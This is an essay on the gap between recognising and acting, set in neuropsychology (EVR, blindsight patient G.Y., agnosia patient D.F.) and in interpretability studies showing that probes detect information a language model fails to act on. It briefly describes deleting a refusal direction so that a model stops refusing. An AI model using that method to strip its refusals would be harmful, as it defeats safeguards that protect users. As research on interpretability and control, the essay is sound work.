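# Recognizing Without Acting: What Brain Dissociations Can and Cannot Teach About Controlling AI

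## What it means to recognize a state without acting on it

In neuropsychology, a dissociation occurs when brain damage impairs one ability but spares another that normally goes with it. Some dissociations separate recognizing something from acting on it. A patient may describe the sensible thing to do but not do it, or point correctly at a light while insisting that he saw nothing. During the 2020s, researchers studying the internal activity of AI language models, the programs behind chatbots, began to report similar gaps. A model's internal activity contains information that would have improved its answer, but the model answers as if it lacked that information.

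A standard example is an accountant known in the literature as EVR. Surgery had removed the orbital and lower medial parts of his frontal lobes, roughly the areas above the eyes and toward the midline, on both sides. Afterwards he could not do his job properly, and simple tasks took him hours. Yet his IQ was still over 130, and he scored well on tests of executive function, the planning and self-control he would have been expected to lose. Newstead, Lewis and colleagues (2022), in *The Paradox of the Frontal Lobe Paradox*, describe the case as an early example of what some clinicians call the knowing-doing dissociation, in which a patient can talk through a logical course of action but fails to carry it out, despite understanding the instructions and having no motor deficit. The evidence for this dissociation is thin. Newstead and colleagues found only 28 relevant documents, including seven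 case studies, six of them from before 2000, and found position papers citing one another as evidence.

The machine case comes from vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. *To See or To Please* (2026) compares the internal activity of nine such models when the picture is real and when it is blank. A simple classifier given that activity distinguished the two conditions with at least 99% accuracy in every model. Yet one model made up answers about the blank picture 99.4% of the time, while another did so only 1.1% of the time. The classifier could detect the difference in both models, so the presence of that information alone cannot determine whether a model invents an answer.

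### The claim that detection gives control

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what happens inside a network while it produces its output. Much of its appeal for safety rests on the claim that if we find where a model represents something, we can change what the model does about it. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) call this aspiration "controllability". They also identify its unstated assumption that the pattern of activity that best detects a behaviour is the same as, or close to, the pattern that controls it.

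Researchers who steer models, altering their internal activity mid-run, rely on the premise most directly, and they have had some successes. Galeone and colleagues cite a 2024 study of refusal by Arditi and colleagues, in which a single pattern separated harmful requests from harmless ones. When the researchers deleted that pattern, the model stopped refusing. A year earlier, Li and colleagues had found patterns related to truth and added them during a run to make answers more honest. Steering sometimes works, but it is still unclear whether these cases are typical.

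Regulators may also assume, though less explicitly, that understanding a model lets people correct its errors. The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for users to detect "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance", and under 2025 draft guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration, clinicians should be able to tell when a model errs. Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, argue that both texts make this assumption, which held up poorly in their own test on medical triage. Their reading goes somewhat further than the passages they quote, which cover only detection. A doctor who notices a bad recommendation can overrule it without changing the model's internals, so the problem mainly affects plans that depend on repairing a model from within.

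In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability for safety, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn that researchers may identify a mechanism, confirm by experiment that it causes a behaviour, and still be unable to control that behaviour reliably. Other parts of the network can take over from a part that has been changed, and a method that works on one model may fail on the next. Barez and colleagues regard these as open problems, not as fundamental barriers.

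### Four things that "it knows" can mean

Much of the disagreement comes from the verb "to know", which covers at least four different situations. Suppose a driver's front left tyre is slowly losing air, and the car has begun to pull left.

In the weakest sense, the driver "knows" that the tyre is soft if the information is *decodable*, meaning that an outside observer could recover it from the driver's internal state. For example, an engineer with sensors on the driver's arm muscles could infer a soft tyre from a slight change in strain since yesterday, even if nothing later in the driver's nervous system used that difference. In a stronger sense, later processing *uses* the information. The driver's hands hold the wheel a few degrees to the right, which keeps the car in its lane, but the driver would say, if asked, that the car was running fine. In a still stronger sense, the information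 is available for *report*, and the driver remarks that the tyre is going flat, though many people say this and still drive past the garage. In the strongest sense, the information *governs action*, and the driver stops to pump up the tyre.

Holding the wheel to the right is also an action, and the driver does it without reporting anything. So the senses do not form a strict hierarchy, and "governs action" means little unless we specify which action.

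Decodability has a precise core. A state $R$ carries information about a feature $z$ when their mutual information is above zero:

$$I(R,z) = H(R) - H(R \mid z) > 0$$

Here $H$ is entropy, the average surprise in observing a variable, so the formula measures how much less surprising $R$ becomes once one knows $z$. Almost any state carries some information in this sense, because almost everything correlates with something. A representation is an internal state that carries information about something and also makes that information available for the system to use. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, gives the example of a street map of Toronto. The map carries information about the streets and about the ink the printer had in stock, but a person finding their way uses only the information about the streets. If the person could use the map only to soak up spilled milk,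 the street information would not be available in the relevant sense. Yetman also requires that using the information enables robust behaviour and that the state plays a part in the mechanism behind that behaviour. These requirements come close to *causal use*, in which changing an internal state changes what the system does in the way the state's content predicts.

Neuroscientists have long known that the brain may not use all the information researchers can decode from its activity. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes work on human vision in which researchers could decode an object's category from large parts of the visual system, but only some of those signals predicted how people categorized it. *Contribution of spike timing to the neural code* cites a study in which a decoder applied to neural activity distinguished stimuli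 more accurately than the subjects did in their behaviour.

A report about one's own state can be true for the wrong reason. A language model may correctly describe itself as a transformer (the standard design for such models) because it learned the phrase from its training data. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore counts a model's description of its own state as introspective only if it meets several conditions. The description must be accurate, it must change if the state changes, and the state must influence it inside the network, not through text the model has already written.

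The best numbers on the gap between report and action come from healthy people. In *Task rules, working memory, and fluid intelligence*, Duncan, Schramm and colleagues (2012) taught 88 adults five rules for each of two computer tasks and questioned them until every answer was right. They scored a rule as neglected if under a quarter of a participant's responses were correct, an admittedly arbitrary cutoff. Participants neglected 28% of the rules, but in 65% of those cases they could still state the rule correctly at the end. The same group had earlier found that people neglect a rule more when the instructions contain more rules, even if they know they can ignore the others for the moment. The group calls this goal neglect, and it is also typical of major frontal damage.

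### Reading and altering a language model

A language model turns its prompt into a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words. The network then works through several dozen layers, each of which computes an internal state for every position in the sequence (Laubrock, 2026, *Represented but misread*). The numbers that make up these states are called *activations*. A mechanism called attention lets each position use information from earlier positions but not later ones, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms the state at each position separately.

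Neither component replaces what was there before. Each adds its output to a running vector, the *residual stream*, so that after layer $\ell$ the stream holds the original input plus everything that the layers have written so far. In the notation of Barez and colleagues, leaving out a rescaling step and the arguments of the functions:

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\mathrm{Attn}_k + \mathrm{MLP}_k\right)$$

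In Gemma 2-2B, a small open model from Google, this vector has 2,304 numbers and passes through 26 layers. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score for every token in its vocabulary, uses those scores to pick the next token, appends it and repeats the process. An early layer can therefore add information to the vector that remains through the last layer but barely changes any token's score.

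A *probe* is a simple classifier that reads some property from a model's activations, usually by taking a weighted sum of them. Researchers train it on labelled examples, then test it on examples it has not seen. Success shows that the property can be decoded from the activations, but sometimes this reveals less about the model than one would think. Laubrock had models judge whether German texts came from a person or an AI. On short chat messages, a classifier that only counted words in the text did at least as well as probes of the models' activations, so the information was already available from the words in the input.

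*Steering* means adding a chosen vector $v$ to the residual stream during a run, $h \rightarrow h + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. Researchers often compute $v$ by averaging the activations under two conditions and subtracting one average from the other. It is evidence of causal use if steering changes the output in the way expected from what $v$ represents, and does so more than random vectors of the same size.

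*Ablation* removes something to see what fails. The researcher may switch off a whole component or delete one direction from the stream. For a unit vector $v$, deleting the direction means $h \rightarrow h - (h \cdot v)v$. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) points to an earlier method, amnesic probing, which deletes exactly the information a probe has found and measures the effect on behaviour. The probe's accuracy was a poor guide to how much the behaviour depended on that information. Ablation can also mislead. Hu and colleagues give the example of a song region in the zebra finch brain. Silencing it briefly stops the song at once, but the bird recovers its song after permanent damage. Networks also partly repair themselves, so a small effect after ablation does not prove that the missing part was unused.

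*AUROC*, also written AUC, is the usual score for a probe. It is the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. AUROC depends only on the ranking, not on the threshold between yes and no. A model could rank every case perfectly and still answer "no" to all of them, so it is risky to compare a probe's AUROC with the share of cases that the model itself flags.

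In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026), a probe separated valid from invalid conclusions at 0.96, which looked like hidden knowledge. But the difference between the model's own scores for "yes" and "no" already ranked the conclusions at 0.887 without a probe. Much of the knowledge had reached the output, but a badly placed cutoff kept it from showing in the answers. This can't explain every case, because moving a cutoff cannot reverse a ranking, and some models in Laubrock's study ranked the texts backwards. After its final training, Gemma 3 12B scored the equivalent of an AUROC of about 0.28 on the chat messages, where probes typically reached about 0.83.

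### Single and double dissociation

*Brenda Milner* (Kolb, 2022) recounts a clear example of both kinds of dissociation from the psychologist's studies of surgical patients in Montreal. In one test, patients wrote down as many words as they could beginning with a given letter, and in another, they recalled verbal material.

| Site of surgery | Word fluency | Verbal recall |
|---|---|---|
| Left frontal lobe | 35.4 | 18.9 |
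| Left temporal lobe | 57.6 | 12.4 |
| Right frontal lobe | 56.8 | 17.1 |

Taken alone, the left frontal patients show a *single dissociation*, meaning that one ability is impaired while another is spared. This could be because fluency is the harder test, so any brain damage would affect it first. The left temporal patients make that explanation hard to defend, because they were normal at fluency and poor at recall. Two opposite single dissociations make a *double dissociation*, which a difference in difficulty cannot easily produce. Researchers still dispute how much a double dissociation proves about separate systems in the brain.

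EVR and the models that describe blank pictures show single dissociations, with recognition spared and action impaired. Image models that count objects show something closer to a double dissociation. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that in the final layer, a probe could accurately read the count from activations at the objects' positions, yet replacing those activations with ones from another run no longer affected the answer. In the middle layers, the same kind of swap flipped the answer, even though probes there recovered little about the count. If that pattern is common, a search that relies on probes alone will flag activations that don't affect the output and miss others that do.

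### A comparison scattered over several literatures

Both neuroscience and AI research have contributed to the comparison between brains and models. Research on the frontal lobes describes a knowing-doing dissociation. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) uses almost the same phrase for models whose activations indicate fairly well whether they need a tool, such as a search engine, but which often make the wrong choice about calling it. Basu and colleagues write of a knowledge-action gap, and Galeone and colleagues of a detection-intervention gap. According to Hu and colleagues, interpretability researchers have followed a path that neuroscientists took earlier, from studying single cells that respond to one thing, to studying whole populations of cells, to asking what reads the signal out.

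Other researchers apply ideas from clinical neurology directly to language models. *Anosognosia in LLMs* (2026) takes the name for patients' unawareness of their own deficits and applies it to models running at reduced numerical precision. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) ablates parts of models and sorts the resulting errors into categories modelled on aphasia, the loss of language after brain injury. *Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability* (2026) uses a model's errors to predict where a human patient with similar errors would have a lesion. It acknowledges that the match with human anatomy may come from the prediction method, which was trained on data from human patients, and not from the model.

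Clinical words suggest conscious experience, which the evidence does not support for models. Clinicians can ask patients what the world is like for them and use the answers as data. Saying that a model "recognizes" a blank picture means only that an experiment has established one of the four senses, for example that the information is decodable or in use. Yetman makes the same point about representations in general, whose textbook examples, such as the brain's map of a familiar place, are unconscious.

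## Blindsight and the difference between seeing and reporting

Blindsight is a condition in which people with damage to the brain's main visual area respond correctly to things they say they cannot see, though an experimenter usually has to ask them to guess. Researchers broadly agree on what these patients can do but disagree over whether the patients see nothing at all or see something so faint and odd that they don't call it seeing.

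### Vision without the primary visual cortex

Most signals from the eyes to the cortex travel through the lateral geniculate nucleus, a relay deep in the brain, to the primary visual cortex, or V1, at the back of the head. V1 on each side of the brain handles the opposite half of the scene, so someone who loses V1 on the left goes blind to the right of wherever they look, with either eye. Clinicians map the loss by flashing lights at many positions and asking the patient to press a button for each one they see.

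Other routes survive the damage. Branches of the optic nerve run to the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that helps direct the eyes. Fibres from the geniculate nucleus also reach V5, an area that responds to motion, without passing through V1. Signals from fast-moving objects arrive there in about 30 milliseconds. These routes could support some vision, but so could islands of V1 that survived the injury. *From Cortical Blindness to Conscious Visual Perception* attributes some patients' abilities to such islands, but cites other patients who show blindsight without a working V1.

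*A Scientific Approach to Conscious Experience, Introspection, and Unconscious Processing* credits the first demonstration of blindsight to Pöppel, Held and Frost in 1973. Their patients insisted that they saw nothing in the blind area, yet could locate lights there when asked to guess. A year later Lawrence Weiskrantz and colleagues described D.B., who had a lesion in his right V1 and reported seeing nothing on his left. *Visual perception from the perspective of a representational, non-reductionistic, level-dependent account* reports that when D.B. moved his eyes to where he guessed a light had flashed, his eye movements matched its position only weakly. When he pointed, the match was very clear, especially for larger targets. He could also tell an X from an O, and horizontal lines from vertical, well above chance.

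D.B. probably did not see shapes, however. Phillips (2021) reports in *Blindsight Is Qualitatively Degraded Conscious Vision* that when Weiskrantz later matched the orientations of the lines in the figures, D.B. performed at chance. He also could not say whether two letters in his blind field were the same or different. He is an awkward founding case, too, because metal clips in his brain have prevented careful mapping of the lesion, and he seems to have recovered some real sight in later years.

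Much of the later evidence comes from one man, G.Y., who was in a traffic accident at eight. He lost nearly all of his left V1, apart from a small region that serves the centre of gaze, and as a boy he walked into lamp-posts. In some conditions he can tell, almost 100% of the time, which way a target in his blind field is moving.

### How a cautious observer can appear blind

These results seem to need two visual systems, one conscious and one not. Signal detection theory offers a cheaper explanation. Suppose a researcher sometimes flashes a faint light and asks each time whether it was there. On every trial the subject's visual system produces some amount of evidence, which varies at random even when there is no light. Measure the evidence in units of that random variation, so that without a light it has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A light raises the mean to $d'$, the subject's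 *sensitivity*, and leaves the spread alone. The subject answers "yes" whenever the evidence exceeds a *response criterion* $\lambda$. With $\Phi$ for the cumulative normal distribution:

$$P(\text{yes} \mid \text{light}) = 1 - \Phi(\lambda - d') \qquad P(\text{yes} \mid \text{no light}) = 1 - \Phi(\lambda)$$

A subject with a sensitivity of $d' = 1$ and a cautious criterion of $\lambda = 2$, two standard deviations above the noise mean, says "yes" to $1 - \Phi(1)$, or 16%, of the lights and to only 2% of the blank trials. Anyone who judged only by these answers would conclude that the subject was nearly blind.

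Now the researcher shows two intervals, puts a light in one of them, and makes the subject choose. This is two-alternative forced choice. The subject can simply pick the interval with more evidence, so the criterion drops out. The difference between the two amounts has a mean of $d'$ and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$, because the two random variations add:

$$P(\text{correct}) = \Phi\left(\frac{d'}{\sqrt{2}}\right) = \Phi(0.707) \approx 76\%$$

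The same eyes and the same signal give 16% on one test and 76% on the other. This is the same problem of a badly placed cutoff that made a language model's answers look worse than its ranking of the conclusions. *Is blindsight an effect of scattered light, spared cortex, and near-threshold vision?* (Campion, Latto and Smith, 1983) raised this objection early on, and any serious claim about blindsight has had to address it since.

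*Blindsight and visual awareness* (Azzopardi and Cowey, 1998) found that G.Y. was very cautious when answering yes/no questions. His criterion was about $c = 2$, where $c$ is the distance from the midpoint between the two distributions and zero means no bias. (The subject in the example has $c = 1.5$.) In forced choice, his bias was close to zero. For moving targets, this difference in criterion explained the whole gap between the two tests. An observer with $d' = 2$ and G.Y.'s yes/no criterion would also say "yes" to 16% of targets, while scoring 92% in forced choice.

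For static targets, however, Azzopardi and Cowey reported in 1997 that G.Y.'s sensitivity was higher in forced choice than in yes/no detection, even after the correction for $\sqrt{2}$. A fixed criterion can't produce that difference, however cautious it is. Michel and Lau (2021) point out in *Is Blindsight Possible Under Signal Detection Theory?* that the usual relation between the tests held in G.Y.'s intact field, so the discrepancy was specific to his blind field.

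However, a criterion that varies from trial to trial could produce this difference in sensitivity. If $\lambda$ has standard deviation $\sigma$ across trials, the sensitivity measured by a yes/no test falls to $d'/\sqrt{1+\sigma^2}$. With $\sigma = 1$, a true sensitivity of 1 would appear as 0.71, while forced choice would be unaffected. Azzopardi and Cowey proposed this explanation themselves in 2001, and found patterns in the sequence of G.Y.'s answers that fitted it. It does not explain why his criterion would vary for static targets but stay constant for moving ones.

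Experiments on monkeys make simple caution a less plausible explanation for blindsight. In *Signal detection analysis of blindsight in monkeys*, Yoshida and Isa (2015) tested two macaques more than a year after removing their left V1. In the forced-choice task, a monkey had to look at whichever of two positions held the target. In the yes/no task, it had to look at the target if there was one and otherwise keep its eyes still. As a control, the researchers showed very faint targets in the intact visual field.

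| Target | Monkey | Forced choice, correct | Yes/no, targets found | Expected from forced choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the affected field | T | 93.8% | 50.6% | 87.6% |
| In the affected field | A | 92.4% | 58.3% | 84.8% |
| Faint, in the intact field | T | 83.3% | 70.0% | 66.6% |
| Faint, in the intact field | A | 91.2% | 83.9% | 82.4% |

The last column assumes that a monkey either identifies the target or guesses blindly, an all-or-nothing threshold that signal detection theory rejects. Yoshida and Isa avoided this assumption in a second analysis. They varied how often a target appeared, which shifted the monkeys' criterion for responding "yes", and estimated sensitivity from the resulting trade-off between hits and false alarms. Sensitivity in the affected field was still lower for yes/no than for forced choice, while the two did not differ significantly for faint targets in the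 intact field. When targets appeared on half the trials, the monkeys leaned towards "yes" in the affected field, one clearly and the other marginally, so excessive caution does not explain their misses. A criterion that varied from trial to trial still might. Also, a monkey that moves its eyes to earn juice is choosing the response it expects to be rewarded, which is not quite the same as reporting what it sees.

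### Betting on an answer, and avoiding the right one

If "yes" and "no" answers are so open to bias, researchers need another way to find out what a patient is aware of. In 2007, Persaud, McLeod and Cowey tried betting. G.Y. said whether a target was present and then bet money on his answer. Phillips reports that G.Y. was right 70% of the time but placed the best bet only 48% of the time, which suggested that he didn't know when he was right.

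Betting has its own biases, since a person who dislikes losing money will bet low on an uncertain answer even if they have some idea that it is correct. The best strategy also needs no self-knowledge. If a right answer wins the stake and a wrong one loses it, someone who is right 70% of the time gains an average of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 of the stake per trial, so they should bet high every time. G.Y. could therefore have scored perfectly just by working out the odds, and his poor score may show only that he hadn't done so.

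Persaud and Cowey (2008), in *Blindsight is unlike normal conscious vision*, gave G.Y. an exclusion task. They showed him a striped patch in the upper or lower part of his visual field and asked him to name the place where it was *not*. He could do this in his intact field, but in his blind field he tended to name the true location, and he did so more often as the contrast increased. Phillips reports that at high contrast, G.Y. chose the true location 64% of the time when asked to name it and 62% of the time when asked to avoid it.

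The exclusion instruction tests whether someone can use information flexibly, not just whether they are sensitive to it. Someone with no information about the patch would name its true location 50% of the time under either instruction. Under the exclusion instruction, someone who had G.Y.'s information and could use it freely would reverse the answer it suggested, and so name the true location only 36% of the time. G.Y. named it 62% of the time, which means that the information influenced his answer in the wrong direction. A clearer patch strengthens this influence, which helps if the task is to point at the patch and hurts if the task is to avoid it. Researchers have since adapted this logic to test a language model.

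Phillips has an answer to this too. Suppose G.Y. picked the position with the stronger signal, as usual, and switched to the other one only when he felt he had *seen* the patch. With a very cautious criterion for "seen", he would hardly ever switch.

A rough calculation supports this. Scoring 64% in forced choice corresponds to a $d'$ of about 0.5. If G.Y. used his yes/no criterion of $c = 2$ in the exclusion task, then under Phillips's rule he would name the true location on about 61% of trials. He did so on 62%. The result therefore fits faint conscious vision about as well as it fits unconscious vision. A stronger signal could distinguish the two accounts. If the criterion stayed the same, errors under Phillips's rule would peak at about two thirds, then drop below half once $d'$ passed about 2, because G.Y. would increasingly notice the patch and switch his answer. If he could not use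 the signal to choose the other location at all, errors would keep rising towards 100%.

Phillips also doubts that lack of awareness would explain the failure. G.Y. was making slow, deliberate choices. If unconscious information can guide such a choice, it is not obvious why it couldn't guide the opposite one. Calling the information unconscious therefore doesn't give a mechanism for the failure.

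### Faint sight or no sight

Phillips's positive case rests on how easily patients' reports change. In a 2001 experiment by Stoerig and Barth, G.Y. missed nearly every light in his blind field when told to press a button if he "saw" something. When told to press it if he was "aware of something", he responded to the same lights across large parts of that field. In *Seeing without Seeing?* (2008), Overgaard, Fehl and colleagues tested a patient, G.R., who showed ordinary blindsight when she could answer only yes or no. When she used a four-point scale from no experience to a clear one, she seemed to beat chance only where she also reported at least a vague experience.

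Patients also describe experiencing something. G.Y. compared a moving target to "a black shadow moving on a black background", and another time to a mouse under a blanket. He may be responding to little more than the fact that something changed. In experiments by Alexander and Cowey, he told red from blue 92% of the time, but only 48% of the time when he kept his eyes shut until after the colour had appeared. Phillips thinks this explains the patients' caution, because an experience with no colour or shape is not much like seeing, so they say no when asked whether they see.

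Michel and Lau accept that patients are sometimes aware of something, particularly with fast, high-contrast motion. They reply that with static or slow targets of low contrast, a vague sense that something happened would not tell a patient *what* happened. This argument is weaker when the patient chooses between two options, because a vague feeling is enough if one option reliably produces more of it. G.Y. said he told red from green this way. But it's harder to see how the strength of a feeling could tell him whether a target had moved up or down.

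Both sides cite the patient S.L., whose left V1 is completely destroyed, as evidence. In *Blind-Sight vs. Degraded-Sight*, Mazzi, Bagattini and Savazzi (2016) had her judge features such as orientation and colour. She first rated each trial as seen or guessed, and later used a graded scale. Phillips stresses that whenever she reported no experience on the graded scale, she was at chance. Michel and Lau answer that she was at chance on four of the five tasks while reporting awareness more than half the time, so her awareness had little to do with the features she was judging. Their argument seems stronger, because a patient who can barely do the task is poor evidence about what makes people good at it.

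Their best evidence is a 2011 study of G.Y. by Persaud and colleagues, including Lau. The researchers weakened the stimuli in his intact field until he did equally well on both sides. He then reported awareness on 43% of trials in the intact field and 3% in the blind field. He bet high equally often on both sides, so a general reluctance to commit himself is unlikely to explain the difference. But his high bets matched his correct answers less closely in the blind field, so although he knew he was doing well overall, he was worse at telling which guesses were right.

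Phillips replies that equal scores do not imply equal vision. A colour-blind driver can recognise a stop light by its position, while another driver recognises it by its colour. They would score the same but see different things, and might well differ in what they were willing to call seeing. So G.Y. might use one criterion for the left side of his visual field and another for the right. Michel and Lau think this unlikely, since experiments on healthy people suggest that we are bad at keeping separate criteria for separate places.

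Phillips treats the criterion as a matter of how people choose to respond, so a cautious criterion leaves the experience unchanged. Michel and Lau think there may also be a *perceptual* criterion, a level that sensory activity must reach before there is any experience. This would explain why people don't have faint visions of elephants when neurons that respond to elephants occasionally fire with no elephant present. A 2019 experiment on mice provides causal evidence that perception can shift the measured criterion. Jin and Glickfeld used light to alter the activity of V1 neurons on unpredictable trials. The mice became more or less willing to respond, with little change in sensitivity, and the shifts happened too fast to be a change of strategy.

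If that is right, we cannot tell from G.Y.'s $c = 2$ whether he sees. A man who has faint experiences but declines to call them seeing could produce the same number as a man whose sensory signals never become experiences. Phillips prefers his own account because it needs only one kind of criterion, and because a change of wording can shift the reports. Michel and Lau suspect that patients may press "aware" after detecting side effects of the stimulus, such as their own eye movements.

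More data may not end the argument. *Better methods won't achieve consensus*, a later commentary on Phillips's website, argues that researchers first need to agree on how bias and sensitivity relate to consciousness. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel raises a related worry about matching performance in *Is Signal Strength a Confound in Consciousness Research?* (2026). Michel and Lau have argued that because awareness and signal strength can vary separately in blindsight, it makes sense to hold one fixed while studying the other. Schwitzgebel points out that height can also vary separately from bone length, since people are a centimetre or two taller in the morning. Yet nobody would hold bone length fixed to find out whether height helps at basketball, because bone length makes up most of a person's height. If a strong signal is likewise part of awareness, equalizing performance removes much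 of what the researchers wanted to study.

### Acting on what one does not report

We don't need to settle much of this dispute to address the question of recognizing and acting. Both sides accept that G.Y.'s forced choices draw on information that is missing from his ordinary reports. A researcher who had only asked him what he saw would have concluded that the information was not there. Conversely, EVR, the accountant with frontal lobe damage, could say what ought to happen next but then not do it. Neither action nor report is therefore a safe guide to the other.

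The results also depend on which action the researcher tests. G.Y. could point to the patch but could not reliably point away from it. Some theorists add that people with blindsight never act on what is in the blind field unless asked. In a well-known example, a thirsty patient would not reach for a glass of water there. Phillips considers the example fanciful because these patients could not make out a glass, and someone who doesn't believe a glass is there has no reason to reach for it. T.N., who has damage on both sides of the brain and so has no intact half of the visual field to rely on, walked unaided down a corridor and steered around the obstacles in it. Walking and reaching may depend on visual pathways that contribute little to what people can describe. This idea owes much to another patient, D.F., who could handle objects whose shapes she could not report.

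## Vision for recognizing objects and vision for handling them

In 1988, carbon monoxide from a badly vented water heater nearly killed D.F., then 34, while she was taking a shower. She came out of a coma unable to recognize her husband by sight. As Whitwell, Milner and Goodale (2014) recount in *The Two Visual Systems Hypothesis*, she had visual form agnosia, an inability to identify things by their shape. She still sees colours and textures fairly well, but she can't tell a square block from a rectangular one. David Milner and Melvyn Goodale built a theory of vision largely on what she could still do with her hands. *Pointing in Visual Periphery* counts more than 45 published studies of her.

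### What D.F.'s hands could do

In one of the best-known tests, published by Goodale and colleagues in 1991, researchers set a slot at different angles. *How do the two visual streams interact with each other?* reports that D.F. could not turn a hand-held plaque to match the slot's angle while keeping her arm still, but could accurately post the same plaque through the slot. Videos from an earlier version of the test showed her hand starting to turn the right way as soon as it left the starting position.

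Her hands also responded to size. The researchers gave her blocks with different proportions but the same surface area, weight and colour. When she tried to show a block's width with her finger and thumb, the gap between them was unrelated to the actual width. But when she reached out to pick a block up, she opened her finger and thumb on the way, and opened them further for wider blocks. Researchers call this grip scaling and usually measure it as a slope, the number of millimetres the widest opening grows for each extra millimetre of object width. With her eyes closed, she could show a width of 5 cm as accurately as anyone else, so poor finger control did not explain her errors in the first task.

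Milner and Goodale explained this with two pathways that anatomists already knew. Both start in the early visual areas at the back of the brain. The *ventral stream* runs forward to the inferotemporal cortex, low on the side of the brain, and the *dorsal stream* runs up to the posterior parietal cortex. In 1982, Ungerleider and Mishkin proposed from studies of brain-damaged monkeys that the ventral stream identifies objects and the dorsal stream locates them. Ten years later, Goodale and Milner kept much the same role for the ventral stream but proposed that the dorsal stream guides movement.

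They argue that the two jobs need different computations, according to the summary by Franz, Gegenfurtner and colleagues in *Grasping Visual Illusions* (2000). To guide a hand, the brain must compute the object's position relative to the hand quickly and precisely, and it can discard the result almost at once because the object may move. To recognize an object, it can work more slowly and less precisely, but it must take the surroundings into account and remember the result.

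D.F.'s brain scans fit this fairly well. She has lost a ventral area involved in recognizing shapes on both sides of her brain, but a dorsal area that is active when healthy people grasp things is also active when she does. Her memory for what she has just seen fits too. If an experimenter takes an object away and D.F. has to show two seconds later how she would have picked it up, she no longer adjusts her grip to its size, while healthy people still do after 30 seconds. Yet she opens her hand wider when pretending to pick up an orange than a strawberry, so she remembers the sizes of things she knew before the accident. According to Whitwell and colleagues, she fails after the delay because she never perceived the object's shape and so has nothing to remember.

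### People who see an object but miss it

Optic ataxia looks like the opposite condition. People who have it can describe an object in plain view but miss when they reach for it and have to grope around. *Assessing higher-order visual functions* gives the example of a patient who cannot reach accurately for keys by sight but may find them with eyes closed if someone rattles them. The usual cause is damage to the posterior parietal cortex, in the dorsal stream.

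The problem can be limited to one arm reaching on one side. *Optic ataxia as a model* (Cavina-Pratesi, Connolly and Milner, 2013) describes a patient, M.H., who reaches inaccurately when he uses his right arm for something on his right. He can reach the same place with his left arm, so he must be able to see where the object is. His right arm works well on his left side, so weakness or clumsiness can't explain the errors. He seems to have lost the ability to use what he sees on the right to guide his right arm.

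D.F. and these patients appear to form a double dissociation, since she can handle objects whose shapes she can't report and they have the opposite problem. A delay makes the contrast sharper. *Posterior cortical atrophy* describes a few people with optic ataxia who shape their grip better if the object disappears and they have to wait before moving. The usual explanation is that waiting forces them to rely on the ventral stream's memory of the object, which is intact in them but missing in D.F.

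However, this comparison mostly relies on different parts of the visual field for D.F. and for patients with optic ataxia. People with optic ataxia usually misreach for things off to one side. *Two Visual Pathways in Primates Based on Sampling of Space* points out that nearly all studies find little wrong when patients look straight at the target, and that their perception is also impaired away from the centre of gaze. Most of D.F.'s successes were with objects straight ahead. Hesse and Schenk (2013), in *Grasping and Pointing in Visual Periphery*, report that her reaching and grasping were significantly impaired for objects off to the side. So D.F. and a typical patient with optic ataxia might both pick up a block straight in front of them and both miss one off to the side.

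Hesse and Schenk considered two explanations: either some movements need the ventral stream, or D.F. has mild optic ataxia. Whitwell and colleagues have good reason to favour the second. D.F. has damage on both sides of her brain where the parietal and occipital lobes meet, and a study of 16 people with optic ataxia found that their lesions overlapped most in that region and the neighbouring precuneus. This means that her damage is not confined to the ventral stream.

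The double dissociation therefore depends on a smaller group of patients who have trouble even with objects straight ahead. One such patient, who had damage to both parietal lobes, reached badly for these objects and did not shape the hand properly to pick them up.

D.F.'s spared abilities are not quite normal, either. When Himmelbach and colleagues compared her earlier results with those of 20 new control participants, she was slightly worse at posting the card and chose poorer places to grip pebble-shaped objects. She shows what statisticians call a "strong" dissociation, in which a patient is impaired on both tasks but much more on one, rather than a "classic" dissociation, in which the patient is impaired on only one.

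### Whether D.F.'s hand needs to feel the object

D.F. also feels the block every time she grasps it, but not when she estimates its width. In *No dissociation between perception and action in patient DF* (2012), Thomas Schenk tested whether she was using touch to make up for what she couldn't see. He had her reach behind a mirror for a cylinder that she saw reflected in it. Her grip scaled normally when a matching cylinder stood where the reflection appeared to be, but the scaling disappeared when her fingers closed on air.

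Whitwell, Milner and colleagues replied in *DF's Visual Brain in Action* (2014) with a new version of the mirror test. The cylinder D.F. saw was 3.5, 4.8 or 6 cm wide, but the one she grasped behind the mirror was always 4.8 cm. She therefore touched a cylinder on every trial but could not learn the width of the one she saw by touch. The researchers also ordered the trials so that copying the width of the previous cylinder would have produced no scaling. The table gives D.F.'s slopes and the average slopes for 24 healthy people in this test and several others.

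| Task | D.F. | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| Grasping a cylinder in direct view | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| Grasping behind the mirror, matching cylinder | 0.33 | 0.55 |
| Grasping behind the mirror, always the same cylinder | 0.22 | 0.40 |
| Showing a cylinder's width with finger and thumb | 0.65 | 1.03 |
| Grasping a block | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| Showing a block's width with finger and thumb | 0.06 | 0.95 |

D.F.'s grip still followed the width of the cylinder she saw in the mirror when touch was uninformative. The slope relating her grip to that width was about half the controls' average. This was only one standard deviation below the average, but a test on a single patient can't detect a modest deficit. Her grip was at least as consistent as the controls'. The correlation between the width she saw and the opening of her hand was about 0.85, against about 0.71 for them. Touch didn't correct her judgements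 of width either. When she picked up each block right after estimating its width, the slope for her estimates was still only 0.08.

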